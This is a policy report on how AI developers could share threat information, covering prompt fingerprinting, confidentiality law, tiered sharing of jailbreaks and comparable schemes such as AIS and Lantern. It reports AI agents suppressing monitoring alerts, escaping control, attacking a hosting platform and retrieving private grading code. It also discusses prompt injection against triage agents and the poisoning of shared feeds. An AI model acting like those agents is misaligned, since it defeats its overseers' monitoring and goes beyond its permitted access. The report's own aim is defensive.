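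The BinaryShield system first removes names, account numbers and other personal details from a prompt. A language model turns the remaining text into a long list of numbers that represent its meaning. BinaryShield replaces each number with a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if it isn't, then flips some of these bits at random to produce a fingerprint. If each bit has an 88% chance of staying unchanged, two fingerprints of the same text agree on about 79% of their bits (0.88² + 0.12²), while fingerprints of unrelated texts agree on roughly half. With several hundred bits, that difference is easy to detect.

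In the Microsoft tests, BinaryShield scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 means finding every related attack with no false matches. An older kind of fingerprint scored 0.77. In a simulation of a large company's traffic, BinaryShield linked attacks correctly 79.2% of the time, which was 93% as good as a version without privacy protection.

Any fingerprint that lets B recognise a prompt also lets B test a guess. If B suspects that a certain law firm asked A's model about a certain merger, B can write the likely question, compute its fingerprint and compare. Random noise makes it harder to reconstruct an unknown prompt but doesn't prevent this check. Similarly, Camalan and Celiktas note in *Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Intelligence* that statistical methods can still link anonymised threat data to individuals. The safest course is to fingerprint only prompts that a person has confirmed as attacks,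 which leaves innocent users' questions out of the exchange.

### What regulators keep secret and what they can use

When a company reports to a regulator, the law protects it much better from competitors obtaining the report than from officials using the report to punish it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. It has applied since August 2, 2025, as has the duty to report serious incidents. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must store it securely. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

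Article 78 includes exceptions to this secrecy. It preserves the protection that EU trade secrets law gives people who disclose a secret to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. It also leaves authorities free to issue warnings, such as one about the storage software in the earlier example of stolen model weights.

Companies can slow such warnings by claiming too much of a report as trade secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade secrecy claims among the problems of enforcing the Act. If a company marks every line of its report as a trade secret, officials have to consider each claim before they warn anyone, and meanwhile the thief may be trying the same login trick elsewhere. A company could prevent this delay by attaching a half-page summary that the AI Office may forward at once.

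In the United States, anyone can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made withholding easier in 2019 by ruling that a company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information counts as confidential if the company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary, so a developer that briefs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should get one in writing.

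California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. It also requires officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before they pass reports to other parts of government. New York's general public records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would seriously harm a company's competitive position. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts cyber threat indicators from both federal and state disclosure laws.

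These exemptions don't stop the agency that receives a report from acting on it. The AI Office can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the no-admission statement on the office's reporting form doesn't change that. By contrast, the 2015 Act forbids federal and state authorities from regulating companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement, on the basis of indicators the companies share with the federal government.

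The Frontier Model Forum warns in its May brief that information sharing loses value quickly if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. This is a good reason to shield voluntary warnings from penalties and lawsuits, but a weaker reason to shield mandatory reports, because a company could then escape punishment for carelessness by reporting the incident. A regulator could instead encourage reporting by reducing fines for companies that report promptly and fully, and increasing them for companies that hide incidents.

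### When an incident account becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and marking a message between two companies confidential does not by itself protect it. A judge can restrict who sees the message, but will usually let the plaintiff's lawyers read it. If A's engineer writes to B, "We saw the alerts in June and let the run continue," a plaintiff can present that sentence as A's own admission. Courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a company was negligent. A therefore runs less risk by describing its new monitoring than by explaining why the old monitoring failed, even though other developers often need the explanation more.

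B takes on some risk by reading the message. If B ignores the warning and its own agents cause similar damage a month later, the warning is evidence that B could have foreseen the damage.

California's November suit against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face depends heavily on what the company knew in advance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Some of the state's material comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Under subpoena, OpenAI handed over copies of messages it had sent to outsiders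 about selected incidents. The state doesn't name the recipients, but a warning to another developer would be the same kind of external message.

The complaint also includes OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A lawyer at another company could conclude from this that every disclosure gives future plaintiffs evidence.

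But California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little and obstructing the investigation (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Silence wouldn't have prevented investigations either. In August, Alabama issued its own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a coalition of 15 states demanded information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI replied to California's suit that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

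California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe up to $400,000. The total could run into billions of dollars if the court instead counted every Californian reached by a misleading safety statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and obey court orders about its testing, either of which could matter more than the penalties.

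#### Privilege, statutes and anonymity

Companies often try to protect an internal investigation by having lawyers direct it. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers documents prepared for expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, and companies can easily lose the protection. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the security company Mandiant wrote a report for the bank's lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

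Attorney-client privilege is poorly suited to protecting shared information. A developer that sends a privileged document to a competitor usually loses the privilege unless the two companies have a common legal interest, and wanting safer models may not count as one. The developer can keep its lawyers' analysis private and send the competitor a separate technical note, but the note is not privileged.

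Statutes can offer stronger protection. Under the 2015 Act, nobody can sue a company for properly sharing an indicator, and sending one to the federal government doesn't waive privilege or trade secret protection. But the Act protects only the sharing itself, so the company is still liable for any carelessness that the shared facts reveal.

The 2022 law on which CISA is basing its incident reporting rule addresses this problem. Courts can't accept a company's report to CISA as evidence, and plaintiffs can't demand it or any drafts written solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs can still demand the server logs and the engineers' original messages. This is sensible because victims keep access to the evidence and the company can write a candid report. Congress or a state could extend this protection to accounts of AI incidents that developers send to a regulator or a recognised sharing body. Most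 accounts of misbehaving agents don't have it now.

Anonymised reporting needs no new law. A trusted intermediary such as the Forum could receive A's account, remove A's name and forward the rest. *Anonymous CTI Sharing* (Mousa, Lameski and colleagues) proposes a technical system for anonymous exchange because companies are reluctant to share when they fear for their reputation. But in a group of six, recipients can often guess who wrote a report. Anyone who read the news would have recognised OpenAI from an account of about 700 agents that attacked a model-hosting platform. A court could also order the intermediary to reveal A's name if it had kept a record, but if it destroys the record, nobody can ask A a follow-up question.

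For small failures that many companies share, anonymity is probably enough. A company could report that an agent escaped through an outdated software package without giving the date, the model or the purpose of the test. For a major incident, the useful details also identify the company, so only a statute can protect a full account.

### Sharing dangerous material

A collection of jailbreaks is more dangerous than any single entry. If each jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on a given model, a thief who steals one will probably fail. With ten, the chance that at least one works is about 89% if they succeed or fail independently. If the collection also records which models each jailbreak defeats, the thief doesn't need to test them. Biological test prompts, even without answers, show which steps experts consider difficult. If the prompts leak into a model's training data, the test also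 no longer measures what the model can work out for itself.

Companies that hold a collection of working jailbreaks should keep it away from their own agents too. In July, OpenAI's agents got into the company's research systems and retrieved private grading code, so they could also have reached a folder of jailbreaks on the same network. Deleting each jailbreak once every member has fixed it would also leave less for a thief to take.

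#### Tiered access

Recipients need different amounts of detail. The Frontier Model Forum hasn't described how it will control access to the sensitive tools it plans to share beyond its members. The table shows how tiered sharing could work for a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

| Who receives it | What they get |
|---|---|
| All participating companies | What kind of help it unlocks, how severe the problem is and which type of safeguard it defeats |
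| Safeguard engineers at companies with vulnerable models | A filter, and a test of whether their own model is vulnerable |
| A few named and vetted specialists | The working prompts, on a computer that doesn't allow copying |

The weak point is the first decision about severity. If A marks everything as highly dangerous, engineers at B wait for a specialist's approval while attackers use a jailbreak already circulating on a public forum. Small companies may have no vetted biologist, so they would never get access to the third tier.

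#### Sharing the fix without the attack

Developer A can send developer B a filter that recognises a jailbreak without sharing the jailbreak itself. This works best when the filter examines ordinary text, because it then doesn't depend on the inner workings of A's model. But B needs something to test the filter on to confirm that it works. Anyone who steals the filter can also run millions of invented prompts through it and partly work out the jailbreak from the ones it blocks.

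A could keep the wording that gets past the safeguards but replace the biological question with a request for a made-up password that the model is instructed to protect. B could then test its model without handling any biology. However, an attacker who gets the wording can still put the biological question back.

Another option is for a neutral body to send the prompts to B's model and tell B only how many succeeded. B's servers would normally receive the prompts, so B could read them in its logs unless the test ran on machines that neither side controlled. A government tester could provide these machines, though this would add some delay. B would learn that it has a problem but perhaps not how to solve it, so the test and the filter are more useful together.

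#### Findings about dangerous capabilities

A warning about a model's abilities can help a competitor even if it contains no technical secrets. Suppose developer A tells developer B that A's new model can design a working virus after additional training on laboratory records. B's safety staff now know what to test for. B's researchers also know that this kind of training works and is worth funding, and they will still know it even though the Forum limits how they can use the information.

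A developer can limit how much a warning helps a competitor by describing the danger and omitting how the model acquired it. Most of the protective value is in a message such as "Before your next release, test models without safeguards for help with virus design." The developer's test scores, training data and schedule would mainly help the competitor catch up. Even a limited warning gives away some of the developer's advantage, because a competitor that knows a goal is achievable will search harder for a way to reach it. A company unwilling to accept that loss can share the warning with only a government tester.

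#### How long to wait

Software researchers often give a vendor about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. A similar delay makes sense for a jailbreak, but developers who aren't told about it during that time would be unprepared if attackers discovered it on their own. If attackers have a 10% chance of doing so each month, the chance over three months is about 27%. In the earlier example, sharing a jailbreak with five recipients created a 10% chance of a leak. On these invented numbers, A should tell the five companies immediately and delay only the public announcement.

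The result can change with the material. If a jailbreak took A's experts six months to find, attackers may have only a 1% chance of finding it each month, or about 3% over three months. A leak of the prompts is then a larger danger than attackers finding the jailbreak themselves, and A would do better to send the filter first and the prompts later, if at all. Developers may also need different amounts of time to block the same jailbreak. If A needs a week and B needs two months, a deadline based only on A's repair would expose B's users.

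### False entries in a shared feed

Attackers can also try to put misleading information into the exchange. If they take over a member's account, they can report an innocent company's network address as the source of an attack. They can also do this without an account by sending malicious requests through that company's network, which a developer may then report in good faith. If attackers submit a few hundred harmless biology questions labelled as jailbreaks, other companies' filters could learn to block similar questions from students and doctors.

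A shared jailbreak is text written to make a model misbehave. Many companies now use AI agents to sort incoming security information, and an agent that reads a jailbreak could follow the instructions hidden in it, a risk that lists of network addresses don't pose. Recipients should therefore open new entries in an isolated system, where the agent can't access customer data or the internet and can't change any filter by itself.

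Digital signatures prove which member sent an entry and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the entry is true. B can partly check whether it is true by testing it on accounts B already trusts. If a genuine indicator wrongly flags about 0.1% of innocent accounts, it should match roughly 10 of 10,000 trusted accounts. An entry that matches 500 is either a mistake or sabotage, and B can reject it before it affects anyone.

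This check won't catch a false entry aimed at one customer, since that customer probably isn't in the sample. B has to review the account and find its own evidence of abuse before suspending it. B also needs a quick way to withdraw an entry, because five other companies may have acted on the same false report. A record of where each entry came from makes this possible and shows which members' reports have often been wrong.

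## What comparable sharing schemes have achieved

AI developers publish almost no figures on the results of sharing, and the Frontier Model Forum has given no totals for its first year. Schemes in other fields have published more. The US government runs an automatic feed of cyber threat indicators, online platforms exchange signs of child abuse and terrorism, and aviation workers report near misses in confidence.

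### Automated Indicator Sharing

The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a way for companies to send it threat information. The department launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs it. A participant's server sends an indicator, such as a network address. Software checks it for personal information and passes doubtful entries to a person. CISA then removes the sender's identity and shares the indicator with the other participants' servers. Taking part is free and voluntary.

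The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, published the yearly figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The totals include some defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
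| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general partly attributed the earlier part of this fall to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply indicators, according to the 2024 report quoted by The Record. The number of indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, which CISA partly attributed to a federal partner that stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The 2025 audit puts that partner's contribution at about 9 million indicators.

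The total for 2024 overstates the recovery. A cybersecurity company that joined in March supplied 83% of the indicators in the collection for federal agencies and 89% of those in the public collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so CISA probably counted the same ones twice. Without that company, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

Many of the indicators were also hard to use. The inspector general's staff interviewed eight participants for *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), and they generally said most indicators came with too little context to act on. Some indicators pointed to harmless addresses, and a recipient that trusted them could block legitimate traffic. CISA had too few staff to improve the indicators' quality, and a staff shortage had also led it to shut down the dashboard that counted them. The auditors couldn't confirm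 the totals for 2019 and 2020, so the peak in the table is uncertain.

In 2022 CISA began to score indicators by whether other sources supported them, which lets recipients filter out weak ones. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), in which seven inspectors general reviewed 2023 and 2024, found that complaints continued. The Commerce Department still received many indicators without enough information to tell whether they were current. A security centre at the Treasury said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall using information shared under the 2015 Act as evidence. But indicators are meant mainly for blocking attacks, so their use in prosecutions is a poor measure of their value.

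The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption was in force throughout 2023 and 2024, but in the joint report the Justice Department's inspector general still listed companies' worries about antitrust and regulators among the barriers to sharing. A new exemption for AI developers, which is under dispute, would probably reassure only some company lawyers.

In 2025, ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked said that AIS was useful, and all ten were private organisations. Organisations that found it useless may already have left. CISA spends about $1 million a month on the system, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

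Much of what AIS carries would also suit AI developers, who exchange network addresses and domain names too. But AIS serves organisations in many industries, and CISA officials reported that participants struggled less with the volume of indicators than with finding those relevant to their own sector. Six companies with similar products should find this easier. They could still repeat the mistake of judging an exchange by its volume. CISA has concluded from a decade of AIS that security staff still need speed but value context and precision over volume.

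### Lantern and child abuse

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of 60 technology companies against online child sexual abuse, launched the Lantern sharing scheme in 2023. Among the schemes with published results, Lantern is the most similar to one AI developer warning another about a banned user. A company that finds abuse on its service first acts under its own rules. It can then send the other participants a signal, such as a web address, an image hash, a keyword or details of an account. Recipients investigate on their own services before they act.

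By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Web addresses and hashes made up 96% of them. Only 6,941 signals, under 1%, contained account information, which is what developer B would need to recognise the phishing group that developer A had banned. This may be partly because an account identifies a person, and a false accusation of child abuse can ruin someone's life.

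The Tech Coalition also publishes what recipients did with the signals. The 2024 results in the table come from the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Companies that reported outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

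More companies took part and reported outcomes in 2025, yet the number of accounts they acted on fell by more than two thirds. The Tech Coalition notes that patterns of abuse are changing and that companies increasingly share signs of earlier-stage grooming, which may be harder to act on. One company could also have acted on an unusually large number of accounts in 2024. The totals don't show what caused the drop or how many matches were wrong. The Tech Coalition describes them as a minimum because companies report outcomes voluntarily, but they could also overstate Lantern's effect, since a company may credit Lantern with an account it would have found anyway.

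Individual cases show more clearly how the signals help. While assisting a police investigation, Meta found signs that a network was selling abuse material and shared them through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 linked accounts. The payments would have been hard to connect to abuse without Meta's explanation. In a case from Brazil, the storage company MEGA checked a link that Meta had shared, disabled it and closed four accounts. It then found more related accounts and sent signals about them back through Lantern. Public reports of AI threat sharing include no comparable example of a recipient sending back its own findings.

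Lantern already carries some AI threat information. Companies shared about 5,000 AI-related signals in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026). The signals can include prompts. At least two of the Forum's members, Meta and Microsoft, take part in Lantern.

The rules are meant to prevent one company's suspicion from leading every company to impose a ban. Each signal needs a label from a common list of types of abuse, and companies must complete yearly training. They can't accept signals directly from governments, and they must disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access, according to a human rights assessment by BSR, an organisation that advises companies on social responsibility. BSR also found that this voluntary design is vulnerable to legal pressure, which could push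 companies to act on every signal automatically or keep them from taking part. An AI developer might react the same way if a court could later ask why it had ignored a warning.

BSR's independence is limited because it worked for the Tech Coalition, but the criticisms it published are specific. The Forum isn't known to have commissioned a similar review of its agreement.

Companies can share information about child abuse more easily than about most AI misuse. Abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, so companies rarely disagree about whether to allow them, and sending a rival the hash of one reveals no commercial secrets. AI developers would need to explain each signal more and expect more disagreement, because many requests to their models fall into the gray zone that OpenAI describes.

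### The terrorism hash database

Companies disagree more about terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. When a member finds a propaganda video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database, and other members can search their services for copies. Small changes, such as a different image size, generally don't prevent a match, as they would with exact hashes of prompts.

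Civil liberties groups criticise the database because outsiders can't tell from a hash what the video shows. The same footage may be propaganda on one account and part of a news report or evidence of a war crime on another. If the first company mislabels the footage, every member that automatically removes matches repeats the error. The person who posted it may be able to appeal to each platform but never learn where the error started. GIFCT publishes totals for the database, but these don't show how many hashes are mistaken.

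Making such a database fully public has drawbacks too. BSR, which mentions GIFCT's database in its advice on Lantern, warns that openness can help abusers manipulate a scheme and can expose its members to legal scrutiny. It suggests showing some information only to selected outsiders and publishing the rest.

Checking a random sample would suit a shared collection of jailbreaks or banned accounts. Suppose a vetted reviewer draws 200 random entries from a feed of 10,000 and finds six wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, or about 300 entries in the whole feed, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 6%. The reviewer could publish those numbers without revealing any jailbreak or customer. The sample would also give members an early warning if attackers had started planting false entries.

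### Confidential reporting in aviation

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who almost took off from the wrong runway could therefore explain that two signs looked alike, and airports with similar signs could check them.

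*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a November 2025 paper from researchers at RAND and GovAI, treats the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a gold standard for voluntary reporting. The system had received more than 2 million reports by 2023, an average of about 42,000 a year since it began in 1975. NASA regularly sends the industry feedback on hazards, and the reports have revealed problems that other sources missed. The paper attributes the system's success to its protection for reporters, NASA's lack of power over airlines, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

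Protection and a neutral operator are evidently not enough if companies don't expect to learn anything. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Railroad Administration, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

The paper compares nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It covers only industries with well-established reporting, so it can't show how often attempts to set up reporting fail. A single system is rarely used both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering their mistakes. The paper suggests that AI may need several systems, each with one purpose. This supports the Forum's wish to separate sharing from reporting, but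 not relying on voluntary sharing alone, since airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA whether or not their pilots also report to NASA.

Near misses are far more common than serious harm in healthcare. In one hospital study that the paper cites, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. The earlier AI example used 60, so a regulator that hears only about serious incidents could be missing even more than the example suggested.

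There is some evidence that mandatory reporting works too. A study cited in the paper found that when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by a further 13.1%. These figures measure harm to the public, unlike the counts of indicators and closed accounts. The EU could face a similar loophole, since OpenAI may already be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

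### What the Forum and the AI Office have and lack

Five conditions repeatedly helped these schemes when present or caused trouble when missing. The table shows whether the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Office meet each one.

| Condition | Experience elsewhere | Forum | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for the sender | Encouraged reports in aviation | Confidentiality and limits on use, but little protection from lawsuits | Secrecy, and reports don't admit fault, but the office can impose fines |
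| Context with each signal | Often missing in AIS, helped Block find accounts in Lantern | Separate protocols for each category, contents not public | Strong, since reports cover the chain of events and later the cause |
| Feedback to contributors | Expected in Lantern, regular in aviation | None publicly known | No duty to send anything back |
| A body that analyses | NASA in aviation, too few staff in AIS | Produces test sets and a draft rating scale for jailbreaks | Has technical staff, but no published analysis of incidents is known |
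| Published statistics | Revealed the decline of AIS | No totals | None publicly known |

Feedback would be the easiest thing for the Forum to improve. Each recipient of a jailbreak could answer four questions within a week: whether the jailbreak works on its models, whether anyone has used it on them, whether the recipient has changed anything, and whether the entry contains a mistake. A sender that learns four of five recipients were vulnerable has more reason to send the next jailbreak. The answers would also give the Forum the statistics it lacks.

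The choice of which figures to publish also matters. If AIS had reported how many indicators led a recipient to block an attack, its staff might have noticed the lack of context sooner. Lantern's figures for closed accounts and removed content come closer to measuring use, but rewarding members for high numbers could encourage them to close accounts too readily. The Forum would need to count successful appeals and withdrawn entries as well as useful matches.

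The AI Office can demand a detailed report, but it also enforces the law, so a developer has good reason to send it no more than the law requires. The EU could keep mandatory reports with the AI Office and let a body that can't impose fines receive voluntary accounts of near misses. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive these accounts, because it tests models but doesn't regulate their developers. The three main bills in Congress would put a regulator in the same department as the centre, which would make it harder to keep voluntary reporting separate from enforcement.

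### Where the comparisons are weak

The Forum has six members, while AIS had 304 participants at its peak. Engineers at six companies can get to know one another and ask for missing context, which is difficult with an automatic feed. But a small group depends heavily on each member. AIS lost most of its indicators when one agency left, and the Forum could suffer a similar loss if the company with the best jailbreak researchers stopped contributing. With so few members, readers could also often guess which one a statistic described.

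Threat information may also go out of date faster in AI, where a jailbreak may be obsolete within months. The hash of an abuse image remains useful for as long as copies circulate, and airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson that takes NASA a year to work out can still prevent accidents. Delays like those at the Treasury would therefore do more damage in AI, and an office that waited for a full analysis before warning anyone could issue its warning after the model had gone out of use.

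Rivalry between developers is the most serious obstacle to copying aviation's reporting schemes. An airline loses nothing by telling another about a confusing runway sign, but a developer that reports its agents escaping a test may reveal how capable its next model is. The November 2025 paper warns that competition could discourage voluntary reporting in AI, and notes that developers are already reluctant to share details of their models and training data. It also excludes outside attacks on AI systems, so its lessons apply better to misbehaving agents than to stolen model weights.

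In aviation, individuals can also file reports. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, and labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. The AI industry has almost no unions, and an engineer who described a near miss to an outsider might break a confidentiality agreement. After the October dismissals at OpenAI, few engineers there would take that risk without legal protection, and SB 53 doesn't create a neutral body to receive reports of ordinary near misses.
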